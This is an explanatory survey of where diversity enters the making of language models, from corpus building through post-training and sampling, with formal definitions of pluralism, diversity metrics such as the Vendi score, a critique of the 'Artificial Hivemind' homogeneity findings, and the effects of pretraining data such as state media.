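# Where diversity can be introduced in the making of AI models

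## The stages of making a model and the kinds of diversity

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies and research institutes make these models in stages. They gather text, choose a design for the network, train it on the text, train it further so that it answers requests, and put the result into a product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. Many of them ask similar questions of a fairly small number of models, so it matters how varied the answers are and whose outlook they reflect.

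Researchers use "diversity" to mean how much one model's answers vary, how much models differ from each other, or how wide a range of values the answers express. Developers can increase or reduce any of these at almost every stage of making a model, sometimes on purpose and often as a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as accuracy.

### From corpus to product

For commercial reasons, few developers publish the details of how they make a model. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the developers also released the data, the code and the intermediate versions, so it is a good worked example.

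The first stage is assembling the corpus, the text from which the model will learn. Collecting, cleaning and curating it is a large operation (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They removed duplicates and repeated some of the documents they rated highly, which left a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens. This stage determines which languages, places and opinions appear in the corpus, and how often.

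Developers also choose an architecture, the layout of the network. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the preceding text that matter most for the next prediction. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The architecture sets how many weights there are and how they connect. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Before training starts, a program fills the weights with random numbers. These starting values and the order of the training documents help determine which of many possible solutions training reaches.

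Most of a model's learning happens in pretraining. The network takes in a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty, called the cross-entropy. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, this pushes a model to reproduce the proportions of opinion in its corpus, with allowances for overfitting. Suppose that in the corpus a certain question precedes "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = 0.7. A model that put everything on "yes" would incur an enormous penalty whenever "no" turned up. The proportions it learns are those among people whose writing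 got into the corpus, who are not a representative sample of humanity.

The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this way. In the "midtraining" stage that followed, Ettinger and colleagues did two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and merged the results. They finished by training on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which has been pretrained on a large corpus but not yet trained to follow instructions. The boundary is a little blurry in practice, because the midtraining mix deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning of the kind used in later training. Pretraining determines the knowledge, styles and opinions that all later stages draw on.

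Base models make poor assistants. Given a question, one may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, turns it into something that answers. It usually has three parts:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. It fixes the form and tone of an answer.
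- **Preference training** uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Either way, this part fixes whose taste counts.
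- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model attempt a task and rewards the attempts that succeed. For mathematics and code a program can do the checking. This fixes which ways of solving a problem the model comes to favour.

Ettinger and colleagues made three lines of models from one base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The finished base is their branch point, after which variants of a model stop sharing weights and develop separately. All three start with the same gaps from the base's training corpus. For the 32-billion-weight Think model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation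 at the time of use, so these durations probably understate the influence of the late stages.

After training, the weights are fixed, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a random draw picks each token according to them. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. Sampling therefore determines which of the model's possible answers a user sees.

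At deployment, developers build the model into a product. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls part of this "system integration": developers combine the model with components that make it more capable or safer, such as search tools and filters, and many keep updating it after release. At this stage the company also sets the standing instructions and decides what users may change. The last stage is the population of models in use side by side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a dozen families of language systems as examples, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. The makeup of this population results from what many organisations train and release and what users and businesses then choose, so no one decides it as a whole.

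### One model or many, answers or values

Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Between-model diversity is how much the answers or errors of different models differ. A group of models can easily have one without the other. Suppose five assistants each answer a request for a girl's name by drawing at random from the same list of forty. Someone who asks one assistant ten times will usually get nine or ten different names, so within-model diversity is high. Between-model diversity is zero, because knowing which assistant gave a name reveals nothing about the name. If each assistant instead always gave the same name, different from the others' names, between-model diversity would be high and within-model diversity would be zero.

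Real models can lack variety both within each model and between models. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a metaphor involving time. By default, the models repeatedly wrote about rivers. Jain and colleagues suggest that making each model more varied may also make models less alike, though it need not, as the five assistants with their shared list show.

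Variety of answers is also different from variety of values. Suppose a model writes twenty essays on whether voting should be compulsory. They open differently, use different examples and range from dry to passionate, but all of them support compulsory voting. The model would score as diverse on a count of distinct words or arguments, but a reader who thinks the state should not fine people for not voting would find no essay that shares their view. Conversely, a set of one-word "yes" and "no" replies varies little in expression but may still reflect a real difference in values.

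### Three definitions of pluralism

Researchers tend to use the word "pluralism" for diversity of values, and Sorensen and colleagues defined it in three precise ways. Here, *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response and *M* is a model.

**Overton pluralism** means that a response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. With *R* as the set of reasonable prompt-answer pairs, the window for a prompt is

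*W*(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* },

and the model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for *x* covers all of *W*(*x*).

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully takes on a perspective when asked to. Let *A* be a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of thought or particular values. The model is steerable with respect to *A* if, for every *a* in *A*, the response *M*(*x*, *a*) is consistent with *a* or follows from it.

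**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives answers in the proportions found in a stated population *G*. For every possible response *y*,

P(*M* answers *y* to *x*) = P(a member of *G* answers *y* to *x*).

Suppose that in some country 50% of people oppose compulsory voting, 30% support it and 20% would accept it for national elections only. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all three positions, with their reasons, in one reply. A steerable model gives an answer against penalties for abstaining when prompted to respond as a libertarian, and one in favour of them when prompted to respond as someone who sees voting as a duty like jury service. A distributionally pluralistic model, prompted a thousand times for its position in a few words, answers "no" about 500 times, "yes" about 300 times and "national elections only" about 200 times.

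The Overton model could give every user the same reply, word for word, and so have no within-model diversity. The distributional model depends on within-model diversity, yet each user sees only one opinion. The steerable model may look uniform until someone changes the request. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular can conflict.

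Each definition also leaves someone with a large decision to make. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model presents fringe claims as serious possibilities, the "false balance" familiar from journalism. Steerability needs a list of acceptable perspectives, and broad labels on that list encourage stereotypes. Distributional pluralism needs a population to match, and the right one is not obvious for a general assistant with users everywhere. A model that matches a population also repeats common opinions often, including harmful ones. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* distinguishes two levels of choice. The first is which values to implement and how to measure them, and the second is who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process.

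*LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) makes a related distinction between procedural pluralism, which concerns how developers make a model, and behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values the model expresses in use. A company could achieve procedural pluralism with very little behavioural pluralism if it convened a carefully mixed panel of citizens, averaged their judgements, and released a model that expressed a single opinion on each question.

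### Pluralism beyond the single model

All three definitions describe one model at a time. Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, propose extending the project to the whole system in which people make and use models, building multiplicity into every level through technical methods and social and economic incentives. Their taxonomy has four levels of intervention: data, architecture, fine-tuning and ecosystem. For each level, they analyse the incentives that keep models alike, the possible benefits of plurality, and ways to achieve it.

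Another version of the abstract of *Model Plurality* has "training method" where this one has "fine-tuning". Fine-tuning begins once a base model exists, so that term leaves the pretraining run without a level, while "training method" can include it. Neither term obviously covers sampling settings or a product's standing instructions, both of which affect what users read.

Lu and Van Kleek worry that similar models favour some values over others, reinforce arbitrary biases, and homogenise people's *ontologies*, roughly the categories into which they divide the world. Haghighi, Landay and Rosner (2025) argue that ontologies need attention separately from values. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then varied the request by saying they were from Iran, writing in Persian, or first stating that everything in the world is connected. People can disagree about whether a tree includes the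 soil and fungi around its roots without disagreeing about values, and an opinion survey would never detect that difference. Mushkani (2026) makes the same point with examples from city life. Software turns a street into a list of visual features and a community's judgement into a benchmark label, and each conversion determines which distinctions matter before anyone has weighed up values.

*Model Plurality* argues that pluralism should let new values emerge as well as represent existing ones. A model that matched English opinion in 1700, for example, would seldom have objected to slavery. None of the three definitions of pluralism requires a model to let new values emerge. A distributionally pluralistic model gives probability zero to any answer that nobody in the population *G* gives. The Overton window excludes answers that have neither evidence nor sizeable public support. A steerable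 model can be steered only to perspectives that somebody has already listed.

Lu and Van Kleek argue in a position paper that models with meaningful differences could create the conditions for human values to keep evolving. This is hard to test because values change over decades, and a model that differs from its rivals may differ only in its mistakes. People also changed their values long before language models existed. The narrower worry that uniform models might slow such change therefore seems easier to defend than the hope that varied models will help it.

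### Reasons for wanting diversity

People who ask for diversity often want different things. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes three concepts of diversity in groups of people, each with its own rationale. Its numerical example can be restated in terms of a panel of twenty people. Group A dominates a society and makes up 40% of it. Groups B, C and D make up 20% each, and D has a history of exclusion.

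Under the *egalitarian* concept, the ideal panel has five members from each group. The rationale is equal participation and the hope that a balance of perspectives will produce more hypotheses. Under the *representative* concept, the ideal panel mirrors the society, with eight members from A and four from each of the others. The rationale is representative democracy. The *normic* concept measures how far a panel departs from the dominant group, or how closely it matches an ideal that gives extra weight to the excluded. The rationale is justice and the idea that people at the margins of an institution may see faults in it that its beneficiaries miss.

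One lopsided panel might have twelve members from A, four each from B and C, and none from D, and another might have twelve from D, four each from B and C, and none from A. Egalitarian measures, such as those that ecologists use for species, give both panels the same score, because swapping the names of groups doesn't affect it. A representative measure gives a higher score to the panel heavy in A, because replacing four of its members would make it match the society, while the panel heavy in D would need eight replaced. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest the opposite ranking, which looks like a mistake given their own figures.) A normic measure gives a higher score to the panel heavy in D. Anyone who reports "the diversity" of such a panel, or of a dataset, has therefore chosen one of these kinds of measure.

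Making a model involves the same choice between concepts of diversity. Overton pluralism resembles the egalitarian concept, since it gives a view held by 20% a place beside one held by 50%. Distributional pluralism applies the representative concept to answers. Neither has a normic element. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give an example in which the right concept for choosing people to label training data depends on a detail of the task. Hate speech in Spanish uses different words in different countries, so there is a case for labellers who match the mix of dialects. When the difficulty is that the majority no longer notices certain slurs, that is a reason to include more labellers from the groups those slurs target.

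Another reason for diversity is better performance, though this depends on the conditions. Members of a varied group can make up for each other's weaknesses, so the group can do well on complex tasks even when its members are less able on average. People in mixed groups are also less prone to assume that everyone already knows what they know, and less afraid to dissent. But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that studies pooling many results find mixed effects of social diversity on performance, from positive to slightly negative. Diversity can improve little when tasks are trivial or consist of prescribed steps. They use this point to interpret a much-discussed experiment in which engineers trained algorithms to predict mathematics performance, and the predictions of female and minority engineers were no less biased than those of others. The engineers worked alone on a problem that someone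 else had formulated, with the measure of success chosen for them. This interpretation is fair, but it makes the general claim that diversity is beneficial harder to refute.

All of this evidence concerns people, so it applies to models only by analogy. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note the resemblance to "ensemble" methods, which combine the predictions of several models. The gain from combining them depends on the models erring in different places, so the thing to measure is how much their errors overlap. The mix of models would not need to mirror the population.

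*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives another reason for diversity, which applies only to diversity between models. The paper argues that people should have several paths to an opportunity when algorithms decide who gets a job or a loan. An applicant rejected by one employer's software has a chance elsewhere unless every employer uses the same software. This argument holds even if the software is quite accurate.

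### When variety is a fault

None of these reasons applies to arithmetic. Someone who asks for 17 × 24 wants every model to answer 408 every time. Jain and colleagues generalise this point by listing eight kinds of task and describing what may usefully differ between answers to each.

| Kind of task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
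| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer appears |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution strategy |
| Encyclopaedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
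| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view taken |

Solutions to a maths problem can vary in method while agreeing on the answer. To count the divisors of 196, one solution may factorise the number as 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1)(2 + 1), while another may list the divisors one by one. Both methods are welcome, but any total other than nine is wrong. Encouraging variety is riskier for encyclopaedic questions. Jain and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong idea of what should vary could misrepresent historical events.

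Much therefore depends on which kind of question a prompt is, and people disagree about that too. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as correct if people overwhelmingly agree on it, but at times nearly everyone has agreed on something false. Some behaviour should stay uniform even when the question isn't factual. Sorensen and colleagues mention customer support. Two people who return the same faulty kettle, for example, should be told the same refund terms, however much people disagree about refunds.

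## Measuring diversity and how alike models' answers are

A researcher who asks a language model for a metaphor about time fifty times, to see how varied the replies are, has to decide what counts as a difference and how to turn the differences into a number. These decisions can change the conclusion. For questions with one right answer, researchers often compare models' errors instead. The best-known evidence that different language models give much the same answers dates from October 2025, and critics have since argued that much of the sameness comes from how it was measured.

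### Counting words

The simplest measures count sequences of words. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the measure called distinct-*n* is

distinct-*n* = (number of different *n*-grams in the set of answers) / (total number of *n*-grams).

"Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain eight words in total, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 5/8, or about 0.63. They contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 4/6, or about 0.67.

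This measure takes little compute, but its results depend on text length. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) warns that it can overstate the diversity of a set that includes long texts with many unique words, and understate the diversity of short, repetitive texts.

### Comparing meanings

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow. Developers train the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* answers with arrows *e*₁ to *eₙ*, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

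*d* = 1 − [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*),

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs.

A small change to this measure separates within-model from between-model diversity. Scale all the arrows to length one, and include each answer's zero distance to itself in the average. The mean distance then equals 1 − |*m*|², where *m* is the average arrow, and this is just the variance of the arrows. Variance splits into parts, so if every model contributes the same number of answers,

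total diversity = average within-model diversity + between-model diversity,

where the between-model part is the variance of the models' average arrows.

Mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity increases, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. If a large set of answers divides evenly into two completely dissimilar kinds, the mean distance is about 0.5. With four kinds it is about 0.75, and with eight about 0.875. Each doubling of the number of kinds raises the mean distance by half as much as the one before.

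### The effective number and the Vendi score

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare forests, and one of their solutions is the effective number of species. For answers, it is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed ones. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers of kind *i*, then

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*).

The quantity inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares. Suppose 80% of a model's time metaphors are about rivers, 10% about thieves and 10% about weavers. The rivers contribute 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the entropy, and the thieves and weavers contribute 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230 each. The total is 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The model has used three metaphors, but its answers are about as varied as an even mix of two. If all three were equally common, the effective number would be 3. Doubling the number of equally common answers doubles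 the effective number.

To use this formula, someone must first sort the answers into kinds. The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng does without the sorting. It starts with a table *K* in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the similarity of answers *i* and *j*, from 0 for completely dissimilar to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers *λᵢ* that are never negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares:

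VS = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* log *λᵢ*).

Suppose ten answers consist of eight identical "river" answers, one "thief" and one "weaver", with no similarity between the three kinds. The eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 (the rest are zero), and the score is again 1.9. Partial similarity between different answers lowers the score. Five copies of one answer and five of another, with a similarity of 0.7 between them, have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15 and a score of about 1.5, even though there are two different answers.

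*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores of different orders. A lower order gives more weight to rare items. For the shares of 80, 10 and 10%, the score of order zero counts the kinds and equals 3, while the score of infinite order depends only on the largest share and equals 1/0.8 = 1.25. The paper recommends a low order (0.1 to 0.5) for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. Researchers who agree on what the kinds are can therefore still defend any number of answers from 1.25 to 3, depending on the order they choose.

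### Different words, same idea

The Vendi score works with any suitable measure of similarity. Peeperkorn and colleagues, for example, compute it from *n*-gram counts to measure variety of wording and from embeddings to measure variety of meaning. The results can disagree, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes a test of how much. Crowdworkers wrote sets of replies to the same line of dialogue or story opening. All had to vary their wording, but some also had to vary the content, while others had to keep it nearly constant. In one set with nearly constant content, five replies to a question about the first 20 minutes of something all mean that nothing much happened. In a set with varied content, the replies range from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?"

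Measures based on *n*-grams were poor at telling such sets apart. Embeddings and similar methods did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. Tevet and Berant also varied a language model's temperature and found that the *n*-gram measures tracked it closely. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a model's text rather than its content, at least in the models of 2020.

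Answers with nearly the same *n*-grams can also differ in meaning, since adding a single "not" can reverse an opinion. Embedding models have improved greatly since 2020, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) still found low agreement between word-based and meaning-based measures, and judged the meaning-based ones more reliable.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

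Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are to one another on requests that people actually make. They selected 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and sorted them with help from GPT-4o. The 26,070 open-ended requests, which allow many good answers, make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat. About 58% ask for creative content, and 15% ask for help with brainstorming.

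Jiang and colleagues put 100 requests from Infinity-Chat to more than 70 models and discuss 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, with sampling limited to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They embedded the answers with an OpenAI model and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model to the same request. In 79% of cases the average exceeded 0.8. For comparison, answers paired at random from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0. They report that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

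Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.81. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen produced the same nine words. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 answers most similar to each other from the 1,250 that the 25 models had written. These 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas all of them would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering.

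The most widely shared example was a plot in which Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 metaphors about time to two dimensions. The answers appeared to form just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Jain and colleagues had already noticed that three models often compared time to a river, and Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern across 25.

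### Clusters and thresholds re-examined

In September 2026 a group of critics published a re-examination of these results. They used responses from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and collected new responses from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Further analysis did not support the two clusters. Reducing the embeddings of the original time metaphors to two dimensions kept only 18 to 19% of their variation. With more dimensions kept, three clustering methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the original responses. The individual counts are not very informative because they depend on the settings, and very coarse settings do produce two clusters. More usefully, the critics had a language model read every response and record what it compared time to. The comparison was to a river in 80.5% of the 750 new responses and 90.2% of the 2,150 original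 ones. Among the original responses, the next most common comparison was to a thief, at 4.5%, and only 3.3% used weaving.

This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. A pool with one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones is, if anything, more uniform than one with two big ideas. The length of the tail is also uncertain. By the critics' count, the effective number of metaphors in the original responses is 7.1, but it falls to 2.1 when one model that tended to reply with long lists is excluded. Among the 617 new responses that committed to one metaphor, it is 1.9.

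Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. Of twelve topics the critics tested, answers from the same model were most alike on time, with an average similarity of 0.85, and least alike on food, at 0.74. In a sample of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for about 68% of answers about time and 23% of answers about nature.

The more important objection concerns the 0.8 threshold. To know whether a similarity is high, one needs a null distribution, which is the range of values to expect if the supposed effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with random pairs, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an essay on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question are more alike than that, because they share a topic, a language and a rough length. The critics therefore looked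 at pairs of answers to the *same* request that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways:

| Comparison | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different requests | About 0.11 | Almost none |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model, 15 requests) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering, 50 requests) | 0.72 | 32% |

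So two answers can score above the threshold without sharing an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the first pair has the higher cosine similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 61.2% of pairs above 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues reported is still two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The exact ratio may not be reliable, because the text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes 61.2% as a share of individual pairs, but the chart beside it appears to follow an earlier one that sorts requests by their *average* similarity. If so, the ratio compares two different quantities. The critics' null also has a weakness, which works in the opposite direction. They built it from models' answers, so any writing style that all the models share raises the null and makes the remaining gap look smaller than it should.

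The evidence that different models give similar answers is the weaker part of the original case. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found, 0.71, is about what one would expect from two different ideas. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, which is also hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, a random draw of 50 would include about 22 of the 25 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. In the critics' own data on time metaphors, total diversity is 0.301 and diversity within models is 0.144, so differences between models account for about half of the total. Some of that half may come from format, because a few models offered several metaphors where others gave one.

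The finding that individual models repeat themselves holds up better. The critics measured an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in agreement with the original result. By this measure, the newer models were no more varied. The river also dominates both sets of responses. The claim of two clusters does not hold up, and neither does the use of 0.8 as a sign that models have converged on an idea. The critics also reject the conclusion that developers must fix the problem in training, partly because rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity.

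*Artificial Hivemind* had already acknowledged some of this in its discussion of limitations. It says that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of creative variation.

### People as the point of comparison

Neither side measured how varied people's answers would be. The worry behind the word "hivemind" is that models' writing is less varied than the human writing it may replace, and comparing models only with each other can't show whether that is true. Time as a river is a very old metaphor, so a model that uses it constantly could be reproducing human habits accurately. Even word-for-word repeats need a human comparison, because many people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would give the same answer.

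A matched human sample, in which many people answer the same prompts under similar conditions, has become difficult to collect. The critics ran a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Peeperkorn and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset compiled before language models were in wide use. They took 53 Reddit story prompts from it, along with the first 50 suitable human stories for each, and had each model write 50 stories per prompt. They also gave the models the first 20 tokens of the human stories to keep them on task, which added a little human variety to the results.

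With a sample of human texts, researchers can measure coverage as well as spread. Peeperkorn and colleagues draw a sphere around the embedding of each text, with a radius equal to the distance to its third-nearest neighbour. *Precision* is the share of the model's texts that fall inside the human spheres, and *recall* is the share of human texts that fall inside the model's. A model with high precision and low recall writes plausible stories but misses much of what people write. Researchers could not detect this from a Vendi score alone, because a model's stories can differ from one another and still cover only a small part of the human range.

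### Controlling for quality

A program that prints random words would score very well on distinct-*n*. Because diversity measures can reward nonsense, Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* found that word-based measures worked well on good text, but their accuracy fell below 40% in some cases when the text was poor. Meaning-based measures stayed accurate on both.

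Tevet and Berant found a related bias in people. In their pilot experiments, raters gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but badly written, so the researchers asked them to judge quality first and then ignore it when judging diversity. Raters also struggled with more than ten responses at a time, so human judgement is hard to apply to fifty answers from each of 25 models.

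Jiang and colleagues give a reason to be careful about using models to judge answers. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Automatic ratings, including those from reward models and from language models acting as judges, agreed less well with people's ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the people disagreed among themselves. Researchers studying diversity most need a reliable judge in those cases, since they have to distinguish a different answer from a worse one. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers in their own diversity tests, and the critics left open whether the prompts that increased variety also made the metaphors worse.

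## Pretraining data

The pretraining corpus is the first thing that widens or limits the range of answers a model can give. Developers build it in steps, and each step changes which texts the model is trained on or how often they appear.

### From web crawl to training mix

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, one of the largest collections of such pages. Crawls favour people and institutions that publish a lot and charge nothing for it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that governments have long published their news for free, while traditional publishers are making theirs harder to access.

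A search of the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, found about 3.1 million documents that share long runs of words with news articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That is only 1.64% of the total, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. State media can also make up a large part of the limited text available in a smaller language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts their share of Uyghur web data at 17.8%.

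Next, programs filter the text, discarding spam, fragments and pages in unwanted languages, and often scoring the rest for quality. The choice of filter has had little measured effect on a corpus's politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) had language models classify samples from four mostly English corpora used to train three families of open models. Depending on the corpus, 4.5% to 6.2% of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the four corpora had an average correlation of 0.96, though the two least curated corpora differed from the others in the strength of their leanings on foreign policy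 and free markets. Developers who want their models to differ in outlook therefore can't rely on using different quality filters.

Filters can also target specific content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian state propaganda, which its developers believe nobody had done before in training a language model. They did so partly because a network of more than 190 websites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data rather than to reach readers. Removing such material keeps one government's view from looking like the view of many independent sources. It also deliberately removes a point of view, so someone has to decide which views are reasonable, as with Overton pluralism.

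Deduplication removes copies so that a press release reprinted on a thousand sites doesn't count a thousand times as much as an essay posted once. This usually helps rare material, but reworded and partial copies are hard to catch. CulturaX, a cleaned dataset, still contained about four matching documents for each of the 730,000 state articles that Waight and colleagues started from. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the copied text.

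Developers then decide how much of each source to include. They can raise the share of a scarce source by repeating it, which is called upsampling. Suppose that writing from some community makes up 1 part in 100 of a corpus. Repeated five times, it becomes 5 parts in 104, or about 4.8%. In general, a share *s* repeated *k* times becomes

*ks* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*),

so bringing the same text up to 10% would take eleven copies. If the training budget is fixed, five copies push out nearly 4% of everything else. The greater cost is that repetition adds no new writers. Five copies of a thousand people's writing still contain only a thousand people's views, and a model that sees the same passages again and again begins to memorise their wording and learns less from each further pass. Ettinger and colleagues used upsampling to favour quality, and it could serve variety in the same way, as long as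 there is enough distinct text to repeat.

Developers can also introduce diversity through the late "midtraining" mix. This mix is much smaller than the main one, so the same amount of text makes up a larger share of it. In Olmo 3, a billion tokens make up 1% of the midtraining mix but less than 0.02% of the main mix. (Ceron and colleagues put midtraining at 10% of Olmo 3's training computation, but the token counts imply a few per cent at most.) The political balance of the two mixes is similar. Late data may matter more for smaller languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an earlier Olmo model's answers to moral questions back to matching phrases in its training data, and found that answers in different languages drew on different parts of the mix. One possible explanation in the paper is that English dominates the large early corpora, while useful material in other languages is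 relatively more concentrated in later data.

### Languages, communities and labels

Adding languages is the obvious way to make a corpus more diverse, and Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *The Culture Funnel*. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural content, such as food, holidays, customs and values, and for the places the items described. As they added languages one at a time, starting with English, the number of different places kept rising, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off. The result about places is more reliable, because human annotators mostly agreed on which place a text was about but agreed much less on whether it was cultural.

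A dataset's share of cultural content seems to depend more on how people collect the text than on how many languages it covers. Sahu and colleagues tagged 68% of items as cultural in the Aya dataset, for which a large multilingual community wrote prompts. They tagged 12% in the instruction data for Olmo 3, which covers slightly more languages but contains a lot of mathematics. Both are post-training datasets, and Aya is tiny compared with pretraining datasets, so commissioning text from communities on the scale of a web crawl would be a far larger undertaking.

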